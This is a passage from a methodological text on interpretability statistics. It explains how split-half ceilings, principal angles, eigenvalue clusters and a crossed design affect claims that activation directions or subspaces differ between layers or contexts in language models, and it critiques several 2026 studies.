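The cosine for the back-translated texts exceeded the reference in all 15 comparisons. For Hausa in E2B, for example, the cosine was 0.889 and the reference 0.814. Dividing by the reference would give "true" cosines between 1.06 and 1.78, which is impossible. This is probably because the back-translated sentences derive from the native ones and keep some of their peculiarities, so the sampling errors are not independent. If the two true directions were identical, about 40% of the sampling error would have to be shared to produce the Hausa figures.

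For the other translations, comparing each cosine with its split-half reference changes which comparison looks most different. Human translation had a lower median cosine with the native direction (0.338) than machine translation (0.398), but it also had the lowest split-half agreement in 14 of 15 combinations, so its ceiling was lower. The interval for the gap between reference and cosine excluded zero in none of the 12 available cases for human translation and in seven of 15 for machine translation. The lower raw cosine is therefore not evidence that human translation changed the direction more, although the intervals are too wide to establish that the native and human-translated directions coincide. All the sets cover the same topics, so they may also share some error, which would hide part of a real gap.

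### Ceilings in the clinical-risk study

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, used a split-half ceiling to interpret the cosine between two directions. They asked four models to classify the diabetes risk of 768 patients as high or low. Each prompt stated the cost of a missed diagnosis relative to a false alarm, from 20:1 to 1:20.

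If a model represents these costs correctly, raising the cost of a missed diagnosis and raising the cost of a false alarm should have opposite effects on its activations. Liu and colleagues computed one direction as the mean activation at 20:1 minus the mean at 2:1, and the other as the mean at 1:20 minus the mean at 1:2. A cosine near −1 between them would be consistent with a correct representation, and a cosine near 1 would mean that the activations respond only to the size of the number. To estimate the ceiling, they split the training patients into two halves, estimated the same direction from each half and took the cosine between the two estimates.

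In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the two cost directions stayed close to the ceiling for the first 30 layers, so there is no reason in these data to distinguish the directions there. In later layers it fell to about 0.8, an angle of 37°. By the Spearman–Brown formula, sampling error alone would explain this cosine only if the agreement between halves at those layers were about 0.67. Even after the fall, the two directions are much closer to identical than to opposite, and a direction fitted on one side of the cost scale never reversed its ranking when applied to the other side.

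The ceiling is too low for this comparison because it comes from half the training patients, while the directions come from all of them. The effect is negligible when agreement is high, since 0.98 between halves becomes 0.99 for full samples, but a ceiling of 0.50 would rise to 0.67. The two cost directions are also estimated from the same patients, so they share some of their error, which pushes their cosine up towards or even above the ceiling.

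A larger omission from the ceiling is error due to the wording of the cost sentence. Every patient receives the same sentence at a given ratio, so both halves share any error from its phrasing. Wording clearly affected the models' answers. Of 12 combinations of model and phrasing, only two moved the answer in the correct direction on both sides, and both used the original phrasing. Estimating a ceiling that includes this variation would require many phrasings, with different ones in each half.

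### Subspaces and the choice of rank

For a k-dimensional subspace, the researcher estimates the top k directions from each half of the data and computes the principal angles between the two subspaces. In the spiked covariance model, each estimated direction has a component along the true direction and a random remainder, and the remainders from the two halves are nearly orthogonal. The cosine of each principal angle is therefore about the product of the two estimates' cosines with the true direction, which is the squared cosine between a half-sample estimate and its true direction.

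The running example with three concept directions and 1,024 pairs gives these values, with 512 pairs in each half.

| Strength s | Principal cosine between halves | After the Spearman–Brown step | Actual squared cosine, full sample against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The Spearman–Brown step is accurate for the strong direction and much too pessimistic for the weak one. Doubling the data improves the estimate of a principal component more than that of an average, because it also makes the scores more accurate. The difference is large near the detection threshold, where a direction that the halves fail to reproduce may still be partly correct in the full sample.

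The subspaces estimated from the two halves have an overlap of 0.20 here, while the full-sample subspace has an overlap of 0.53 with the true subspace. The split-half overlap therefore understates the accuracy of the full-sample subspace.

Split halves can also guide the choice of k. The researcher computes the principal cosines for each k from 1 upwards and keeps the largest k whose smallest cosine exceeds a threshold set in advance. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 keeps two directions and a threshold of 0.5 keeps one.

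The search for k should not stop at the first drop in the smallest principal cosine. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 10, 9.5, 6, 5.8 and 2, an error that couples the third and fourth directions rotated both by about 32° within their plane. If the two halves rotate in opposite directions, the smallest principal cosine is 0.44 at k = 3 and returns to 1 at k = 4. Choosing k on the same topics used to report agreement would inflate that agreement, so k should be chosen on separate topics, as Said and colleagues did when selecting layers.

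High principal cosines also do not show that the concept has several dimensions, because both halves may recover variation in topic or length unrelated to the concept.

### Whole subspaces and single vectors in Fisher-IRG

Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, compared the reproducibility of subspaces and their individual spanning vectors. Their method looks for directions in activation space along which a model's predictions are more sensitive around texts with a changed meaning than around paraphrases. For each of 1,800 sentences, they had ten paraphrases and 64 versions with a changed meaning. They found the directions by solving an eigenvalue problem, and the top k span the subspace.

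Subspace agreement is the mean principal cosine between two estimates, and vector agreement is the mean absolute cosine between corresponding vectors. In seven language models, with k = 8, 16 and 32, subspace agreement was between 0.573 and 0.752 and vector agreement between 0.148 and 0.386. In Mistral at k = 32, subspace agreement was 0.743 and vector agreement 0.149. Nearly equal eigenvalues inside a block would produce this pattern.

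However, the subspace measure can never be lower than the vector measure, because the principal angles already use the best alignment of the two bases. Only the size of the gap between the two measures is therefore informative.

The estimates also come from overlapping samples rather than split halves. Tanvir and Zhong describe them as independent, but their implementation drew three bootstrap samples with replacement from the same variants. Two such samples have about 40% of the original variants in common. For a mean direction, this overlap would give a cosine of 0.5 without any signal. The corresponding value for their eigenvalue problem is unknown, so it is unclear how much of the agreement of 0.573 to 0.752 reflects a reproducible subspace. With at most 74 variants per sentence and eight gradient vectors per variant, all the estimates also lie in a space of at most 592 dimensions, where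 random subspaces would agree more closely at k = 32 than at k = 8.

Two sets of results in the study are also hard to reconcile. For Mistral at k = 32, the reported distances between subspaces (the square root of the sum of the squared principal angles) average about 2.45. Unless the distances vary enormously between sentences, the mean principal cosine should then be at least 0.9, but the study reports 0.743.

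The comparison of two estimation methods is more convincing. Tanvir and Zhong estimated 16-dimensional subspaces with Fisher-IRG and with an older covariance-based method, twice each, from what they describe as independent splits of the variants. When their results are converted to overlaps, the two Fisher-IRG estimates overlap by 0.78 to 0.87 across ten language and vision models, while the two methods overlap by at most 0.02. Even if shared variants inflated the first figure considerably, it would be hard to attribute a gap this large to sampling error.

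## Weakly separated directions and measured divergence between layers or contexts

The measured distance between the subspaces estimated at two layers or in two contexts can be large even if the model uses the same subspace in both. Most of this spurious distance comes from trailing directions that cannot be estimated reliably from a few hundred prompts, or from a subspace dimension k that keeps one direction and drops another with a nearly equal eigenvalue. Estimating both subspaces from the same prompts instead makes them look too similar.

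### Measured distance and true distance

Like the largest principal angle, the sin-theta distance in operator norm obeys the triangle inequality. Write D for this distance, A and B for the true subspaces in two contexts, and hats for their estimates. Then

```
  D(Â, B̂)  ≤  D(A, B) + D(A, Â) + D(B, B̂)
```

The last two terms are the estimation errors, so a claim of divergence needs a measured distance larger than their sum.

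A noise-over-gap bound can limit each error. *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026), a statistics paper on relating two blocks of measurements, proves the bound 2‖E‖/g for singular subspaces when the noise norm ‖E‖ is at most half the gap g.

The running example does not meet this condition. With 1,024 pairs, the noise directions alone give the covariance error a norm of about 8, while the eigengap after the third direction is 3. The bound therefore does not apply, and the triangle inequality cannot rule out that the true subspaces are identical, however large the measured distance is.

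The triangle inequality also allows for the worst case, in which the two estimates lie on opposite sides of the true direction. If their errors are independent, the typical angle between them is smaller, and its cosine is the product of the cosines of their angles to the true direction, as for split halves. With 1,024 pairs per context, each estimate of the leading direction is about 25° from the true one. The triangle inequality then allows up to 49° between the estimates, while the typical angle is 34°.

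### Identical subspaces, separate prompts

Suppose two contexts both have the running example's population, whose three concept directions have variances 21, 7 and 4. A researcher collects separate prompts in each context and keeps three estimated directions from each. The spiked covariance formula gives the squared cosine between each estimated direction and the true one. Here, that value is also the cosine of the principal angle between the two contexts' estimates.

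| Pairs per context | Principal angles | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 58°, 81°, 90° | 0.10 |
| 1,024 | 34°, 58°, 76° | 0.34 |
| 4,096 | 18°, 34°, 48° | 0.68 |
| 16,384 | 9°, 18°, 26° | 0.90 |

The true overlap is 1 in every row. With 256 pairs the measured overlap is 0.10, which is 140 times the chance value of 3/4,096. Neither chance nor 1 is the right baseline for two samples of 256 pairs. Comparing with chance would suggest that the contexts are strongly related, while comparing with 1 would suggest that they have little in common.

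With 1,024 pairs, the overlap is 0.66 below its true value, mostly because of the trailing directions. The first direction accounts for 16% of the shortfall, the second for 36%, and the third, which has the smallest variance, for 48%. Keeping only the first direction would give an overlap of 0.68, while keeping ten would give 0.10 because the seven extra directions are noise and differ between the samples.

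Unequal sample sizes can make one context look like an outlier. Suppose three contexts have 4,096 pairs each and a fourth has 256, all from the same population. The three large contexts overlap with one another by 0.68 but with the small one by only 0.21, so the fourth would look different in a heat map of the overlaps.

Equalizing the number of pairs does not solve this if the strength of the concept varies. If one layer had the same three directions but half the excess variance, its overlap with a full-strength layer at 4,096 pairs would be 0.54 instead of 0.68. If a concept's signal faded gradually over the layers, the measured overlap would therefore decline gradually too, even if the directions never changed. Reliability does vary with depth in practice, as the bootstrap scores in the moral-knowledge study showed.

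### A cut through a cluster of eigenvalues

As the Davis–Kahan bounds showed, the subspace is unstable when k separates two nearly equal eigenvalues. Climatologists know this problem from empirical orthogonal functions (EOFs), their name for the principal components of a weather or ocean field recorded over time. North and colleagues published a rule of thumb for it in 1982. The standard error of an eigenvalue λ estimated from n independent samples is about λ√(2/n). If this is as large as the distance to the neighbouring eigenvalue, each estimated eigenvector may be a mixture of the two true ones.

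Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, refer to eigenvalues with overlapping errors as "effective multiplets" and advise against truncating within one. They also give the typical angle, in radians, by which sampling error mixes two eigenvectors:

```
  mixing angle  ≈  √(ρ/n) / (1 − ρ) ,      ρ = smaller eigenvalue / larger eigenvalue
```

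The formula is accurate only when the result is well below 1.

Suppose the population has four eigenvalues, 12, 6, 5.5 and 1, and a sample has 200 pairs. The standard error of the second eigenvalue is 6 × √(2/200) = 0.6, larger than its distance of 0.5 from the third, so the two form a cluster by North's rule. The mixing formula gives 0.81 for this pair, which is too large to be taken as an angle, so the estimated second direction can point almost anywhere in the plane of the true second and third directions. The third and fourth eigenvalues are much further apart, and the formula gives a mixing angle of 0.037 radians, or about 2°, between their directions.

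With k = 2, two samples from this population have an average overlap of about 0.78. With k = 3, the average is above 0.99. Reducing the mixing angle between the second and third directions to about 6° would take roughly 13,000 pairs, while including the third direction in the subspace solves the problem without more data.

A larger sample can make the cut more misleading. Suppose the second and third eigenvalues are 6 and 5.5 in one context, and the same two directions have eigenvalues 5.5 and 6 in the other. With unlimited data and k = 2, the two subspaces share one direction and their remaining directions are orthogonal, so their overlap is 0.5. The estimates are perfectly reproducible, so no reliability check would reveal a problem. But the contexts use the same three directions with slightly different weights, and the overlap at k = 3 is 1.

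This kind of reordering occurs in climate records. *Intrinsic oceanic decadal variability of upper-ocean heat content* (2020) compares patterns from a full time series with patterns from its first 60% and its last 60%. The first two patterns were typically the same in all three versions, while patterns three to five sometimes changed order. If only the first three patterns were kept, a change in order could look like a difference between periods.

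Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, use model selection to decide when two adjacent sample eigenvalues are too close to treat as distinct. They compare a Gaussian model in which the two eigenvalues differ with one in which they are equal, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. This gives a threshold for the relative gap, which is the difference between the two sample eigenvalues divided by the larger one. Pairs below the threshold are treated as equal. They also express North's rule as a relative-gap threshold, with error bars of one or two standard errors, and repeat the calculation with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which has a milder penalty. Their formulas give the following thresholds.

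| Samples | North, one standard error | North, two standard errors | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 44% | 33% | 46% |
| 256 | 16% | 30% | 22% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 8.6% | 16% | 12% | 21% |

The 8% gap between 6 and 5.5 is below every threshold in the table. Szwagier and Pennec applied the BIC threshold to classic machine-learning datasets with at least ten times as many samples as dimensions. All but one had adjacent eigenvalues that the threshold would merge, often among the leading components. They recommend interpreting the subspace of a whole cluster instead of its individual components. The BIC is known to favour simple models, so two eigenvalues below its threshold may still differ, even though the data cannot separate them.

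Some spectra give no good reason to choose one k over its neighbours. For example, if every eigenvalue is 10% smaller than the one before it, every gap is below all four thresholds at 256 samples. In such cases, a comparison should cover a range of k, and a difference that appears at only one value deserves little weight.

### Why North's rule is too lenient for activations

In the running example with 256 pairs, the first direction passes North's rule easily. Its eigenvalue of 21 has a standard error of 1.9, and the next eigenvalue is 7. Quadrelli and colleagues calculate that a leading direction that just meets the criterion should have a cosine of about 0.94 with the true direction, if the remaining eigenvalues are well separated from it. The first direction in the example has an actual cosine of 0.73 with the true direction.

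The remaining 4,093 directions explain the difference. Each mixes with the first direction by only about 0.8°, but together they produce an angle of about 43°. Summing the squared mixing angles over all directions gives an expected squared cosine of 0.54, close to the 0.53 from the spiked covariance formula. For the second direction, the same sum gives 0.24, compared with 0.15 from the formula, because the mixing is too strong for the approximation.

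Quadrelli and colleagues found a very different distribution of error in winter air-pressure maps. For the leading EOF, mixing with the second contributed roughly half of the error, the third to fifth contributed another quarter, and directions after the fifteenth made no significant difference. Checking the neighbouring eigenvalues is therefore a reasonable test for a climate field dominated by a few patterns. For activations, this check identifies bad places to cut off the subspace but cannot establish that a direction is accurate.

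### Two layers, one set of prompts

Comparisons between layers usually use the same prompts at both layers, so the sampling errors are not independent. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, carries these errors from one layer to the next.

Suppose a difference-of-means direction is estimated at layers A and B from 256 pairs. At each layer, the true mean and the noise in the average each have a squared length of 16. The true directions are 60° apart, a cosine of 0.5, and 80% of the noise is common to both layers. The dot product of the two averages is then 8 from the true means plus 12.8 from the shared noise, or 20.8, and each average has a squared length of 32. The measured cosine is 20.8/32 = 0.65, an angle of 49°.

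With independent noise, the measured cosine would be 0.25, an angle of 76°, which is 16° too large. With shared prompts, the measured angle is instead 11° too small. Sharing prompts also makes the usual reliability ceiling misleading. Directions estimated from two full-size samples at the same layer would have a cosine of 0.50, so the measured 0.65 is above the ceiling, and a researcher might conclude that the directions are identical.

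### The crossed design

The solution is to compare layer A on one half of the prompts with layer B on the other half. The procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the topics or templates at random into two halves, keeping each one whole.
2. Estimate a direction at each layer from each half. This gives four directions, A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂.
3. Compute the ceilings cos(A₁, A₂) and cos(B₁, B₂), and the crossed cosines cos(A₁, B₂) and cos(A₂, B₁).
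4. Repeat for many divisions, average each cosine, and divide the average crossed cosine by the square root of the product of the two ceilings.

All four directions come from samples of the same size, so no Spearman–Brown step is needed. In the example, each half has 128 pairs and a noise term of 32.

| Comparison | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, all prompts | (8 + 12.8)/32 | 0.65 |
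| A₁ and B₁, same half | (8 + 25.6)/48 | 0.70 |
| A₁ and A₂, ceiling for A | 16/48 | 0.33 |
| B₁ and B₂, ceiling for B | 16/48 | 0.33 |
| A₁ and B₂, crossed | 8/48 | 0.17 |

The ratio 0.17/0.33 is 0.5, the true cosine. If the two true directions were identical, the crossed cosine would equal the ceiling and the ratio would be 1.

As with split-half agreement, the strength of this evidence depends on how many directions the noise occupies. If the noise is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, 0.17 is clearly below 0.33, but if it occupies only 20 directions, the same difference is very weak evidence. To get an interval for the ratio, the researcher should divide the topics into halves first and then resample topics within each half. Drawing a bootstrap sample before dividing it would put copies of the same prompt into both halves and restore the shared noise.

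The design has a precedent in neuroscience. *Representational maps in the brain* describes similarity matrices built by correlating recordings from different single trials. A representation's similarity to itself is then not automatically 1, and measures how reliable the representation is across trials.

For subspaces, dividing by the ceiling is only approximate. Suppose layers A and B have the same three directions, with strengths of 20, 6 and 3 at layer A and 3, 6 and 20 at layer B. With 1,024 pairs in each half, each layer's ceiling is an overlap of 0.34, but the crossed overlap is only 0.23 because a direction estimated well at one layer is estimated badly at the other. The ratio is therefore 0.66 rather than 1, even though the subspaces are identical. Data simulated with one shared subspace and each layer's own eigenvalues would give a fairer baseline.

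### Confidence and accuracy subspaces

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied why language models state confidence levels that do not match their accuracy. They trained one probe on activations to predict the confidence a model states and another to predict the fraction of times it answers the question correctly. The weight vectors of the two probes had a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Since two concepts can share structure that a single pair of vectors misses, they also extracted ten directions for each concept by repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction.

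The mean principal angle between the two ten-dimensional subspaces ranged from 76.0° to 79.6° across layers, compared with 79.1° ± 0.8° for random subspaces. Miao and Ungar conclude that the two subspaces are nearly as separated as random ones.

The mean angle between random subspaces depends on the dimension of the space. Before fitting, they reduced the activations to their top 200 principal components, which retained more than 96% of the variance. In 200 dimensions, two random ten-dimensional subspaces have a mean angle of about 79°. In the models' full activation spaces of roughly 4,000 dimensions, it would be 87° to 88°. An angle of 79° is therefore evidence of unrelated subspaces only within the reduced space. The reduction could also have discarded shared directions with low variance, which is a real risk given the findings of *Concepts Whisper*.

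The angles also match chance less closely than they appear to. In 200 dimensions, the closest pair of directions in two random subspaces would typically be about 66° apart. The smallest angle in the study was 56.8°, at layer 3, and the lowest mean angle, 76.0°, is well outside the range expected for random subspaces. The two concepts may be weakly related at some layers.

The larger gap in the evidence is that Miao and Ungar do not report how large these angles are between two estimates of the same concept. Stated confidence is a single number, so probes after the first few may be fitting mostly noise. If only one of the ten directions were reproducible and the other nine were random, two estimates of the same concept would have a mean angle of about 72°, only 4° below the lowest value reported for different concepts. The smallest angle is more informative, because it would be near zero if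 both estimates accurately located a shared direction. But if a leading probe direction had a cosine of only 0.5 between two halves of the questions, even the same concept would give a smallest angle of around 60°.

Their removal tests partly make up for this. Removing the ten accuracy directions from the activations left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance, and removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. As a control, removing a concept's own ten directions reduced its probe's explained variance to about zero.

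The control tests reliability. If the two concepts had the same true subspace, an estimate good enough to eliminate one concept's signal should also eliminate most of the other's. It did not, so sampling error probably does not explain the separation. The accuracy loss of up to 28% is harder to interpret. Removing ten random directions would show how much of that loss comes from removing any ten directions. The tests are better evidence than the angles that the concepts are largely separate.

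Miao and Ungar also report that the angle between the difference-of-means directions for confidence and accuracy depends on context. When a model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions was as high as +0.26, at layer 21. When it also solved the problem in the same response, the cosine was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this reversal the reasoning contamination effect.

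Both directions in each condition come from the same activations, so they share noise. If half the examples count as confident and half as accurate, the cosine expected from noise alone equals the correlation between the confidence and accuracy labels. A model that is often most confident on questions it gets wrong would produce a negative cosine even without any concept directions. Miao and Ungar suggest that answering and rating together inflates confidence on the questions a model struggles with most, which would make the correlation more negative.

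Estimating the confidence direction from one half of the questions and the accuracy direction from the other would remove the shared noise, but not the effect of properties such as difficulty, which could separate confident from unconfident examples and accurate from inaccurate ones in every sample. The reversal may well be real, but the cosines alone are not enough to conclude that the model represents the two concepts differently in the two contexts.

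### Relation subspaces in in-context learning

The 98% rule for choosing k in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* can keep noisy directions when samples are small. When Tang, Jiang and colleagues estimated the subspace in Llama-3-8B from more examples, k fell from 69 to 61, then stayed at 61 or 62 with 150 to 210 examples.

The extra directions would lower the overlap in a comparison of contexts. If two contexts shared a 61-dimensional subspace and each estimate recovered it perfectly but added eight noise directions of its own, the overlap would be 61/69 = 0.88. A stable k is also weaker evidence than a stable subspace, since estimates from two samples can both have 61 directions but differ in the last twenty. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the exact number of directions depends on the estimator and the 98% threshold.

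The functional tests in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* are less sensitive to the tail of the subspace than an overlap is. The model's accuracy was 66.0% on clean prompts, whose worked examples followed a consistent relation such as country to capital, and 40.0% on corrupted prompts, whose examples did not. Replacing only the 73-dimensional concept component of the corrupted activations with its clean counterpart raised accuracy to 60.5%, while replacing the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%. If the tail is mostly noise, including it in the replacement changes accuracy little, whereas it would lower an overlap.

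In another test, they tried to make the model follow a different relation by inserting activation components from a prompt that used it.

| Subspace inserted | Predictions that switched to the inserted relation |
|---|---|
| none | 2.5% |
| learned from the relations under test | 58.8% |
| random, same dimension | 2.3% |
| learned from unrelated relations, same dimension | 3.3% |

Sampling error does not easily explain this difference between contexts. If the unrelated relations had the same true subspace, an estimate from their prompts would contain roughly the same leading directions, with an error of similar size. That estimate should then have switched a large share of the predictions, since the learned subspace switched 58.8% despite its own error, but it did no better than a random subspace.

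The argument assumes that both subspaces were estimated from comparable amounts of data and that neither was fitted to the test queries. Testing the cross-task subspace on its own relations is a useful positive control, because a badly estimated subspace would fail on those too. The result also concerns only the subspaces' function and doesn't measure the angle between them, so they could share many directions that have no effect on which relation the model follows.

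### Concept vectors and steering vectors

*From Stories to Features* (2026) applies the crossed design to angles themselves, but compares concepts rather than layers. The study built vectors for 1,036 concepts from stories about opposite poles, such as warmth and coldness. It split each concept's stories into two halves of 500 per pole and measured the cosine between the two halves' vectors, corrected to the full number of stories. It then compared this self-agreement with the cosine to the nearest other concept, measured across halves so that shared noise could not inflate that cosine.

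In all three models, the sine distance from each concept to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated directional noise. For example, if noise alone would put two estimates of a concept 18° apart, the nearest other concept would be at least 48° away.

A ratio of 2.4 is slightly closer to the null value than it seems. If only the self-agreement is corrected to full sample size, half-sample noise inflates the distance between concepts, and two identical concepts would give a ratio of up to about 1.4. The observed ratios are still well above this. The test shows that the vectors differ by more than sampling error, but stories about different concepts may also differ in setting or style, and those differences would appear in every half. The same calculation would work for two layers instead of two concepts.

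*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors from different layers, on the grounds that the residual stream is additive. The vectors are for four kinds of cue in the prompt, each taken at its own layer. In Gemma-3 12B, three of them had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, although their layers ranged from 12 to 41, while the fourth was unaligned. The smaller models showed no consistent alignment. As a baseline, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020.

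The evidence for similarity is stronger than the evidence for difference. Independent noise lowers cosines, so values of 0.49 to 0.82 indicate true directions at least that similar, unless the vectors share prompts and therefore errors. The unaligned vector could represent its cue differently or be a poor estimate, and the same applies to the vectors from the smaller models. Split-half agreement for each vector would distinguish the two cases, because a vector whose estimates differ between halves of the data can't be expected to align with other vectors.

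### What a report of divergence should state

A reader can judge whether two layers or contexts really differ if the report gives the following information.

1. **How the subspaces were estimated.** This includes the centring and the rule for choosing k, which should be the same in both contexts.
2. **The number of independent topics or templates in each context.** The report should also state whether the contexts share prompts.
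3. **The space in which the angles were measured.** The chance value must come from the same space, after any reduction by PCA.
4. **All k principal angles.** An average hides whether the difference lies in a leading direction or only in the trailing ones.
5. **The eigenvalues on both sides of the cut, with standard errors.** If the cut falls within a cluster, the report should repeat the comparison with the whole cluster included.
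6. **The split-half agreement of each context.** This should use the same number of prompts per estimate as the comparison.
7. **The crossed similarity and an interval for its ratio to the ceiling.** The interval should come from resampling topics within each half.
8. **A functional test, if the claim is about what the model uses.** Removing or replacing a subspace needs a control in which the same operation works on the subspace's own concept.

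For the two layers in the numerical example, the report would give a crossed cosine of 0.17, two ceilings of 0.33, and an estimated angle of 60° between the true directions, with an interval of roughly 55° to 65° if the noise is spread evenly. If the crossed cosine had matched the ceilings, the report should give the largest angle in the interval, because a small study can miss a substantial difference.
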